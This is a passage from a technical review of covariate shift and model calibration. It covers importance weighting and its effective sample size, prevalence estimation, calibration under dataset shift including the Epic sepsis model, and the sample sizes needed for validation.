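The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If all outcomes are equally variable, a weighted average of the records is as precise as a plain average of that many records. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 records but 55% of the target population. Its 100 records each get a weight of 5.5, and the other 900 each get a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. This measure accounts only for random error and assumes that the weights are correct, while Meng's effective sample size also accounts for bias.

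Weighting thus replaces selection bias with the problems of a small sample. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients has 50 records per coefficient before weighting and the equivalent of about 15 afterwards, so its predictions will be less stable and probably more extreme.

Large weights also magnify label errors. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 records come from a group that makes up half of the target population, so each has a weight of about 50. The effective sample size is then about 40, and mislabelling one healthy person in this group as sick raises the estimated prevalence by 5 percentage points.

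### Errors in estimated weights

In practice, analysts must estimate the weights from the features of the training records and of unlabelled people in the target population. One standard method, listed in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are equally large, a record's weight is the odds that it belongs to the target set. An overconfident classifier makes the weights too extreme. For example, a record with a 90% probability of belonging to the target set should have a weight of 9, but it gets 19 if the classifier outputs 95%.

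Cortes and colleagues analyse a simpler method, which divides people into groups and estimates each group's chance of selection as the share of its members who have labels. The weight is proportional to 1 divided by this chance, so errors in the weight can be large when the chance is small. In a group of 20 people with a 10% chance of selection, two will have labels on average. If only one does, the estimated weight is 20 instead of 10, and if four do, it is 5.

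They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, using these estimates instead of exact weights changes the model's loss in the target population by at most about

K × (B²/λ) × √(ln(2m/δ) / n₀).

B is the largest inverse chance of selection, true or estimated, and λ is the strength of the penalty on the model. The labelled data contain m groups, and n₀ is the number of people, labelled or not, in the smallest group. The constant K depends on the loss function and the type of model. The result applies to penalised kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between cases, assuming that selection depends only on the features.

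If the smallest chance of selection falls from 10% to 1%, B² grows a hundredfold. Adding unlabelled records reduces the error only as fast as it adds people to the smallest group. A stronger penalty also limits the error, because it makes the model depend less on any one record.

Cortes and colleagues tested estimated weights on nine datasets after selecting records from each in a biased way. Weights based on groups from a decision tree reduced the prediction error on all nine. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the average transformed features of the two sets match, increased the error on four. For Californian house prices, the normalised squared error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with exact weights, 0.375 with the tree's groups and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. For each dataset, they had tried ten patterns of selection and kept the one where exact weights helped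 most, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

### Choosing a model with weighted errors

Ordinary cross-validation measures how well a model predicts people like those in the training data, so it can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model for the target population. Kimura and Hino show that weighting each held-out error makes the estimated loss almost unbiased. But an estimate that is right on average can still be too low in most datasets.

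Suppose a model predicts badly for a group that makes up 1% of the training distribution and 30% of the target population. About 61% of validation sets with 50 records will contain nobody from this group, so their estimates of the loss will be too low. In a set with one person from the group, the group will have twice the influence it should, and the estimate will usually be too high.

Kouw and Loog simulated a milder shift, with a single normally distributed feature whose standard deviation was 0.75 in the training data and 1 in the target population. With two validation records, about two-thirds of 10,000 datasets gave a loss below the average. (The paper's abstract reverses the direction.) The ideal penalty setting was 0.28, but the chosen setting was about 1 too high in the datasets with below-average loss and about 2 too low in the rest. With 32 records, the difference between the two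 groups had nearly disappeared, but they expect problems with more features to need more validation data.

### Clipping and flattening the weights

Analysts can make the estimate more precise by accepting some bias. Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Relative weighting replaces each weight w with w/(1 − λ + λw), which cannot exceed 1/λ. The table shows these methods applied to the 1,000 records with weights of 0.5 and 5.5.

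| Weights | Smaller group's share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,000 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 22% | 862 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 27% | 758 |
| Clipped at 3 | 40% | 500 |
| Full | 55% | 308 |

Only full weighting gives the smaller group its correct share of 55% and removes the bias, but it also leaves the fewest effective records. The best compromise depends on the sample size. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that kernel ridge regression, a flexible penalised method, can learn almost as fast as it would without a shift if the clipping limit rises at a suitable rate as records accumulate. This holds even when the weights have no upper limit before clipping, provided very large ones are rare enough.

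Full weighting can be worse than no weighting when there are few labelled records. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, predicted the birth weight of American babies born in 2024 from 50 to 200 labelled birth records from 2016. They used a linear model with about 20 features and estimated the importance weights with the help of 1,000 unlabelled records from 2024. They compared ten methods in 1,000 repetitions and measured how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition. This excess was 27% larger with full weighting than without weighting when there were 50 labelled records, and 61% larger when there were 150. Clipping the largest tenth of the importance weights hardly helped.

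Their own method fits a model at each of 11 degrees of flattening and averages the models, using the data to decide how much each one counts. It had the smallest excess error at every sample size. With 50 records, its excess error was 8% below the unweighted model's, and with 200 records it was 42% below. The practical gain was small, since all these methods had excess errors below 0.001 squared kilograms with 200 records.

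Another approach applies the weights to a model's errors instead of the outcomes. To estimate an average such as prevalence, *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2020) averages a model's predictions over the target population and adds the weighted average of its errors on the training records. The errors are usually smaller than the outcomes, so large weights do less harm. The method resembles doubly robust estimation, which gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

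### When a model does not need weights

Weighting the tested people in the marker example corrects the estimated prevalence but doesn't change a model that uses the marker, because everyone in each group has the same weight. Weighting helped the logistic regression on three ages because that model couldn't represent the true pattern of risk.

Statisticians have long known that this distinction holds for simple models, and Gogolashvili and colleagues extend it to kernel ridge regression. As records accumulate, the model approaches the best approximation to the truth that it can represent. If it can represent the truth exactly, it reaches the same answer with any reasonable weights, so the analyst can choose the weights that give the least random error. If it can't, the best approximation depends on which people get the most weight. A model trained without weights then approaches the one for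 the training population, and more records won't correct this.

Weighting can therefore do harm when the model is correct. Zhang, Xie and Zhang prove that for a correct linear model with constant noise variance, the unweighted version has the lowest expected error in the target population of all the versions they consider. Weighting also wastes data when the populations differ only in features unrelated to the outcome. If patients in the training data live further from the hospital than those in the target population, but distance is unrelated to their risk, weighting for distance reduces the effective sample size without removing any bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* analyses a model in which ignoring relevant shifts causes bias and weighting for irrelevant ones increases loss.

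### Networks that fit every training case

Weights may have almost no effect on a neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which makes agreement more likely, but it still suggests the weights mattered little.

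This happens because a network that classifies every training case correctly can keep reducing its loss by making its scores larger. The loss on each case is then about e^(−s), where s is the score in favour of the right class. A weight of 100 multiplies this loss by 100, which has the same effect as lowering s by ln 100, or about 4.6. That difference is large when typical scores are around 5 but negligible when they are in the hundreds.

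Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the effect of weights on a linear model depends on whether the model can separate the classes. If it can, it converges to the widest-margin boundary whatever the weights, as in the analysis of imbalanced classes. The weights affect only how quickly it converges, but convergence is very slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the model can't separate the classes, the weights permanently change the boundary.

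Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary use, where training often stops early. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on large coefficients also preserved some of the effect, because it stops the scores from growing without limit, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. However, the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and nobody has a principled way to choose it for that purpose.

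Randomly flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the weights, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. Discarding images from one class did change the predictions, and weighting did not reverse that change.

These experiments used weights for classes, not for types of input. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) reports that the effect of class weights also faded in a small replication, and it tests weights for a changed mix of images. But all the networks in that second test were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so the test provides little evidence about input shift. Byrd and Lipton counted classifications and did not check calibration. A network unaffected by the weights may still be miscalibrated in the target population, and weighting its training data will not correct that.

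### Estimating a new prevalence without labels

Weights based on features are the wrong correction for prevalence shift, in which the disease becomes more or less common. The right correction requires the new prevalence, which the analyst can estimate without new diagnoses from the number of people an existing classifier flags.

Kimura and Hino describe a method for any number of classes called black box shift estimation. It solves the equation Cw = b, where C is the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class. The vector b contains the share of each prediction in the new population, and w contains the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. With two classes, the solution is

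new prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and it flags 17% of patients at a new hospital. The estimated prevalence there is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The odds formula used for rebalancing then adjusts each patient's predicted risk for the new prevalence.

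The estimate depends heavily on the confusion matrix. If the 80% sensitivity comes from only 10 sick patients, of whom the classifier flagged 8, its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, and the estimated prevalence could be from 8% to 20%. For a rare disease, small errors in the false positive rate matter more. If the true prevalence is 2% and the false positive rate at the new hospital is 11% instead of 10%, the estimate is 3.4%.

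A weak classifier enlarges all these errors, because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. With a difference of 10 percentage points, an error of 1 point in the share flagged changes the estimate by 10 points. In the general method, the bound on the squared error of w is inversely proportional to the square of the confusion matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when the classifier can barely tell some classes apart.

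The method also fails if the shift is of a different kind. Suppose the classifier flags everyone with the blood marker, which gives it a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 9.1%. If the share of carriers rises from 10% to 30% but the risk stays at 11% for carriers and 1% for everyone else, the true prevalence becomes 4%. The formula gives 46% because it attributes all the extra carriers to disease. The unlabelled data can't reveal the mistake, but testing 100 random people from the new population would.

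## How calibration holds up when the population changes

An analyst who knows how a population has changed can reweight the data or adjust the predicted odds. Often nobody knows how it has changed, and doctors keep using the model unchanged. Whether its probabilities stay correct then depends on what has changed in the population.

### The pattern each shift leaves

The correct marker model predicts a risk of 11% for carriers of the blood marker and 1% for everyone else. The table shows how it performs in its own population and in three altered ones.

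| Population | AUC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Prevalence shift: the disease is twice as common | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Input shift: three times as many carriers | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept shift: a treatment cuts carriers' risk to 2% | 0.54 | −0.63 | 0.28 |

A prevalence shift leaves the AUC unchanged, because the predictors keep the same distribution among the sick and among the healthy. In this example, it multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 2.04, so the model is miscalibrated until its intercept is raised by ln 2.04, or 0.71. Under an input shift, the model remains calibrated, but the AUC changes with the mix of patients.

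van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, connects these patterns to cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, and clinics differ mainly in how many of their patients have the disease. In prognosis, features such as age and cholesterol cause the outcome, and clinics differ in their patients' features. Diagnostic models should therefore keep their AUC and lose their calibration at a new clinic, while prognostic models should do the opposite.

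In one of van Amsterdam's simulations, a diagnostic model comes from a screening programme where 20% of people have the disease. At a hospital where 50% have it, the true odds are four times the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 50%. In the prognostic simulation, the average risk is 33% both in general practice and at the hospital, but risk varies less among the hospital's patients, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUC of about 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 at the hospital.

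Real validations give this theory some support. Van Amsterdam used a published review of heart disease models to compare each model's original AUC with its AUC in later validations, 1,170 in total. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no numerical data on calibration, so the theory's predictions about calibration remain untested. Many diagnostic models also don't fit the theory's simple division because they include causes of disease, such as age.

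A concept shift can produce almost any pattern of errors. If the treatment cut carriers' risk below 1%, the model would rank patients in the wrong order. If it instead halved everyone's odds, the AUC would stay at about 0.73 and the calibration intercept would be −0.69, just as if the disease had become rarer. The pattern of errors can therefore suggest what changed but can't prove it.

### Errors that cancel until the mix changes

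An input shift is harmless only if the model was right about every type of patient in the first place. Suppose it gives a predicted risk of 10% to patients from two groups. Group A makes up 90% of them in the training population and has a true risk of 9%. Group B makes up the other 10% and has a true risk of 19%. The observed frequency is

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 19% = 10%,

so the model looks perfectly calibrated at this predicted risk. At another hospital, where 60% of these patients belong to group B, the observed frequency is 15%. Neither group's risk has changed, but the errors no longer cancel.

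Let s be a group's share of the training population and e its true risk minus its predicted risk. Calibration requires only that

s(A) × e(A) + s(B) × e(B) = 0.

The smaller group's error can therefore be much larger than the other's. If group B makes up 10% of the training population, an error of 9 points in group B cancels an error of 1 point in group A. If group B makes up only 1%, an error of 50 points in group B cancels an error of about half a point in group A.

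This can happen because the records don't identify the group, or because they contain so few of its members that a penalised model shrinks the difference away. In the first case, the risk for a given set of recorded features differs between the hospitals, which is a concept shift. In the second, those risks are the same at both hospitals, and the model was already wrong about the group when it was trained. Reweighting can help in the second case, but it makes the model rely heavily on a few records.

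### Unfamiliar inputs and overconfidence

Calibration can also fail when the new population includes kinds of cases that the training data lacked. Suppose a logistic regression trained on people aged 40 to 60 estimates that the log-odds of a disease rise by 0.1 per year of age, and it gives a 60-year-old a risk of 20%. It will give a 90-year-old a risk of 83%, although the training data included nobody over 60. Similarly, blur or noise removes information from an image, so a classifier's confidence should fall, but a neural network may stay just as confident while making many more mistakes.

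*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of methods for keeping predictions calibrated when the data change. The researchers trained networks on two standard collections of photographs and tested them on distorted images, using 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew.

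One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration. It divides a network's scores by a single number T, which the analyst chooses using separate labelled images. With two classes and a T of 2, a prediction of 99% becomes 91%. The method worked well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion because T stayed at the value chosen for undistorted images.

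Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such improvement, so the benefit didn't come simply from having a larger model.

### Natural shifts in eight image tasks

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models and tested them on natural shifts in eight tasks (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

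| Task | Classes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Living17) | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Photographs (Entity30) | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, prevalence |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, patients, prevalence |
| Breast density | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, prevalence |
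| Photographs to drawings and paintings | 345 | Type of image, prevalence |

They compared five training strategies: ordinary training, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together, and focal loss. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one, entropy regularisation penalises confident predictions, and focal loss gives less weight to cases the model already predicts well. They combined each strategy with ten recalibration methods, including temperature scaling and more flexible alternatives.

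Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift in seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch. In the two photograph tasks with changed subgroups, this combination had half the ECE of ordinary training. After recalibration, no strategy was consistently better than ordinary training.

The most effective recalibration method for single models added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration images. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks for models trained from scratch. Plain temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifts.

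The textures probably help by making the model less confident. A network may confidently assign a texture to one class, and the equal labels penalise that confidence, which raises T. But the same T applies to every image, so predictions for the original population also become less confident. In five of the eight tasks, calibration improved under shift but worsened on the original population. A hospital that expects its patient population to stay the same would therefore be better off without this method.

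**Foundation models** are networks already trained on very large collections of images. Models fine-tuned from one were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. Size doesn't explain the advantage, since it also appeared when the two networks had the same architecture, and larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Foundation models still benefited from the textures, and temperature scaling with textures gave them the best calibration, averaged over the original and shifted data, in six of the eight tasks.

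**Ensembles.** Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Under shift, errors were lower when temperature scaling was applied to each model before averaging than when it was applied to the average. On the original population, the reverse was true in five tasks. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, even under shift, probably because averaging models that disagree already lowers confidence, and lowering it further makes the ensemble underconfident.

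These results come from fairly large datasets, with 35,000 to 272,000 training images in most tasks. With two classes, temperature scaling changes only the slope, so it can't correct the intercept after a change in prevalence, whichever images are used.

### Fewer training images and other kinds of pretraining

Few studies vary the size or diversity of the training data and then measure calibration under shift. The closest recent example is *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which tests 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on each encoder's output. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table gives averages over four classification tasks.

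| Encoders pretrained on | Accuracy, clear images | ECE, clear images | ECE, cloud at level 3 of 5 | The same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General photographs | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The two groups were almost equal on clear images, but the specialised encoders became much more overconfident under cloud. Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34% at this level of cloud. The encoders' ranking on clear images was also almost unrelated to their calibration ranking under cloud (correlation 0.07).

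The specialised encoders' outputs changed less when cloud covered the image, which may explain why their classifiers stayed confident. But one specialised encoder with similarly stable outputs was the least overconfident of all, so stability alone can't be the cause. The specialised encoders also differed from the others in architecture and training method.

These findings are compatible with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pretraining with no pretraining, whereas Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretraining and kept the encoders fixed. Pretraining can improve calibration under shift, but some kinds may help less than others, even when their images look more like those in the task.

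Other remedies helped only partly. Ensembles of five classifiers reduced the error somewhat under moderate cloud, but for one encoder they increased it at the highest cloud level. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding the least confident tenth of predictions hardly improved accuracy under heavy cloud, because the classifiers were confident when wrong.

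In a separate experiment, Lehmann and colleagues retrained the classifiers on between 1% and 75% of the available images. Calibration was worst with the fewest images. The encoders ranked similarly by accuracy at 1% and 75% (correlation 0.75), but less similarly by calibration (0.28). Because the researchers varied the amount of training data separately from the cloud and noise, the results don't show whether calibration worsens more under shift when the training set is small.

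### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, shows such failures in practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which raises an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation, its developers used more than 400,000 patient encounters, but these came from only three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

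Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare. Calibration was also poor. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

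Liu and colleagues use the model as an example of what can go wrong when training data come from few places, but the definition of sepsis differed as well as the population. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which they considered imprecise. Changing the definition of the outcome is a concept shift, and it could lower the AUC even if the patients were the same.

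A later study helps separate these explanations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one clinical definition of sepsis to 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Even with the same definition, the original model's AUC varied widely between hospitals, from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's second version, which each health system had tuned on its own past patients, did better at every site.

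| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC, version 2 | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A threshold tuned at one hospital would not suit another. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, although sepsis was about equally common at the two sites. The type of sepsis may matter more than its frequency. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan, and sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

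*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when the scores were judged hour by hour. AUCs from different validations are therefore comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way.

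The AUC also differed by age group. It was 0.86 overall, but 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the threshold Epic suggests for initial testing, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore probably get many more false alerts than it would expect from the overall results.

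## Measuring and repairing calibration with few examples

To check whether a model's predicted risks hold for its own patients, a hospital must compare them with outcomes, and it may have few outcomes. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 2% each. If that is correct, the share who turn out to be sick has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/100), or 1.4 percentage points. In 13% of such groups nobody is sick, and in about 5% at least five people are. If the true risk were 4%, double the prediction, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing no more than two cases. Cutting the standard error to 0.2 points would take 4,900 patients.

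### Why a calibrated model shows a calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of calibration gaps regardless of their direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore almost always have an ECE above zero.

Suppose the predictions of such a model are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an analyst sorts n test cases into K bins of equal size.

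- In a bin where the risk is about p, the gap has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) × K/n).
- The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation.
- Over all values of p from 0 to 1, √(p(1 − p)) averages π/8, or 0.39.

Multiplying these gives

ECE from chance alone ≈ 0.31 × √(K/n).

| Test cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
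| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

With 1,000 cases and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ECE of about 0.03. The ECE is smaller for a rare outcome but just as misleading: if 1,000 patients all have risks close to 2%, chance produces an ECE of about 0.011 with ten bins, more than half the average risk.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If half the patients in a bin have a predicted risk of 2% and a true risk of 6%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 8% and a true risk of 4%, both averages are 5% and the gap is zero. The binned ECE can therefore be too low as well as too high, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that adding bins doesn't always make it more accurate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of the ECE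 becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives the largest number of bins that still allows a test to detect a given error. But the formula is for models that predict the whole distribution of a continuous outcome, so it doesn't give the right number for yes-or-no risks.

An analyst can also estimate the bias in the ECE and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the calculation. For a bin with m cases and an observed frequency of ȳ, the analyst repeatedly draws new frequencies from a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance ȳ(1 − ȳ)/m. The average rise in the ECE across these draws estimates the bias.

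This correction is incomplete. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the redrawn gaps have twice the variance of the original ones, so their average size grows by a factor of √2. The method then removes only about 41% of the bias, lowering an ECE of 0.031 to about 0.018. In a bin without events, the estimated variance is zero and the method corrects nothing. Squared gaps are easier to correct, because chance adds exactly its variance to each one. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) corrects them this way and also gives an interval for the result.

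Other methods avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026) lists several, including smoothing the outcomes with a kernel, fitting a curve that never decreases, and measuring how much recalibration would reduce the model's loss. But kernel estimates are highly sensitive to the width of the smoothing window, according to *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026).

### How large a validation study should be

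A simulation can show how much of a calibration plot is due to chance. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated outcomes from the predictions of a model for deterioration in adults in hospital with COVID-19, which made the model perfectly calibrated. They then drew 100 calibration curves, each from a sample of 100 patients with about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%.

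Common rules of thumb ask for at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues instead recommend choosing the sample size by the precision required:

1. Specify the expected prevalence, AUC and calibration, and the distribution of predicted risks in the new population.
2. Choose how wide the 95% intervals may be for the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUC and, if the model will guide decisions, the net benefit.
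3. Calculate the sample size for each measure and take the largest.
4. Simulate 100 or 200 datasets of that size and plot their calibration curves. If the curves vary too much near the thresholds that doctors use, increase the sample.

For the COVID-19 model, estimating the AUC required 347 patients, and estimating the ratio of observed to expected events required 423. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949, so the slope determined the sample size.

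| Patients | Events | Spread of calibration curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 points |

The formula for the ratio of observed to expected events shows why rare outcomes need much larger studies:

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²),

where φ is the prevalence and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. The 423 patients, 43% of whom deteriorate, give an interval from about 0.90 to 1.12 when the true ratio is 1. At the invented disease's prevalence of 2%, the same precision takes about 15,600 people, 313 of them sick.

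The study must also be larger when patients' predicted risks are more alike, because the calibration slope is then harder to estimate. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that 100 or even 200 events can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope when data are limited. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and returns a p-value, because it has little power and doesn't show what is wrong. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) points out that such tests can also reject a correct model too often or too rarely when there are between 50 and a few hundred patients.

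Checking only overall calibration can miss errors, even in a large study. Ebrahim and colleagues examined a model of deaths among 8,873 hospital patients. In the model, risk rose or fell steadily with blood pressure, although both very low and very high values are dangerous. In repeated split-sample tests, a confidence band around the calibration curve hardly ever revealed this error, whereas a test that grouped patients by their features revealed it every time.

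### Low average error and the minority class

The ECE weights each bin by its size, so it can be low even when the few high predictions are badly wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk for 9,800 people, which is correct, and an 80% risk for 200 people, of whom only 40% are sick. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.008. But doctors would treat those 200 people, who include 80 of the 178 sick.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) therefore calculated the error separately for intensive care patients with and without each of 25 conditions. The models used health records, chest X-rays or both. The table gives averages over the conditions, in percentage points.

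| Data used | Overall ECE | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 1.4 | 60.4 | 14.3 |
| X-rays | 9.4 | 54.7 | 5.7 |
| Both | 2.1 | 49.2 | 8.9 |

They then tested selective prediction, in which a model abstains on its most uncertain cases and leaves them to a doctor. As the model abstained more often, its performance on the remaining cases should have improved, but for many conditions it became unstable or got worse. The results were worse for conditions with higher error among the patients who had them. This held for three ways of combining the two kinds of data. For acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, the main combined model had an AUC of 0.86 on all patients but averaged only 0.56 across levels of abstention, although its overall ECE was 0.9 points.

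Lechuga López and colleagues attribute these failures to miscalibration, especially overconfidence about rare conditions. But their class-wise error also depends on how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Gastrointestinal bleeding affected 7.1% of the training patients. A model that gave everyone a risk of 7.1% would be perfectly calibrated in that population, yet its class-wise errors would be about 93 points for patients who bled and 7 for the rest. The health-record model's errors were 92 and 7 points, and its overall ECE was 0.6, so its main weakness was probably poor discrimination.

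Selective prediction can also fail when a model is perfectly calibrated. The correct marker model abstains on carriers first because its predictions for them are less certain: their risk of 11% is closer to 50% than everyone else's 1%. The remaining 9,000 people all have the same predicted risk, so the AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.5. The abstention is still useful, because doctors would review the 1,000 carriers, who include 110 of the 200 sick people. Low prevalence can thus raise the class-wise error and lower the AUC after abstention, which may explain much of the link between the two.

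Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the combined model's average AUC under selective prediction from 0.71 to 0.76, but also raised overall ECE from 2.1 to 4.9 points. The gains were rarely statistically significant for individual conditions. Comparing predicted and observed risks among patients above the treatment threshold, whatever their true outcome, checks the minority class more directly.

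### Recalibrating with few events

Most simple repairs use the equation

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Adjusting the intercept changes only a, temperature scaling changes only b (which equals 1/T), and Platt scaling changes both. Isotonic regression instead maps predictions to risks with a nondecreasing step function, and the data determine the number of steps.

| Method | Quantities estimated | Main weakness with few events |
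|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 1 | Can shift every risk in the wrong direction |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Cannot correct a wrong average risk by shifting the odds |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Unstable slope |
| Isotonic regression | One for each step | Risks of exactly 0% or 100%, and many ties |

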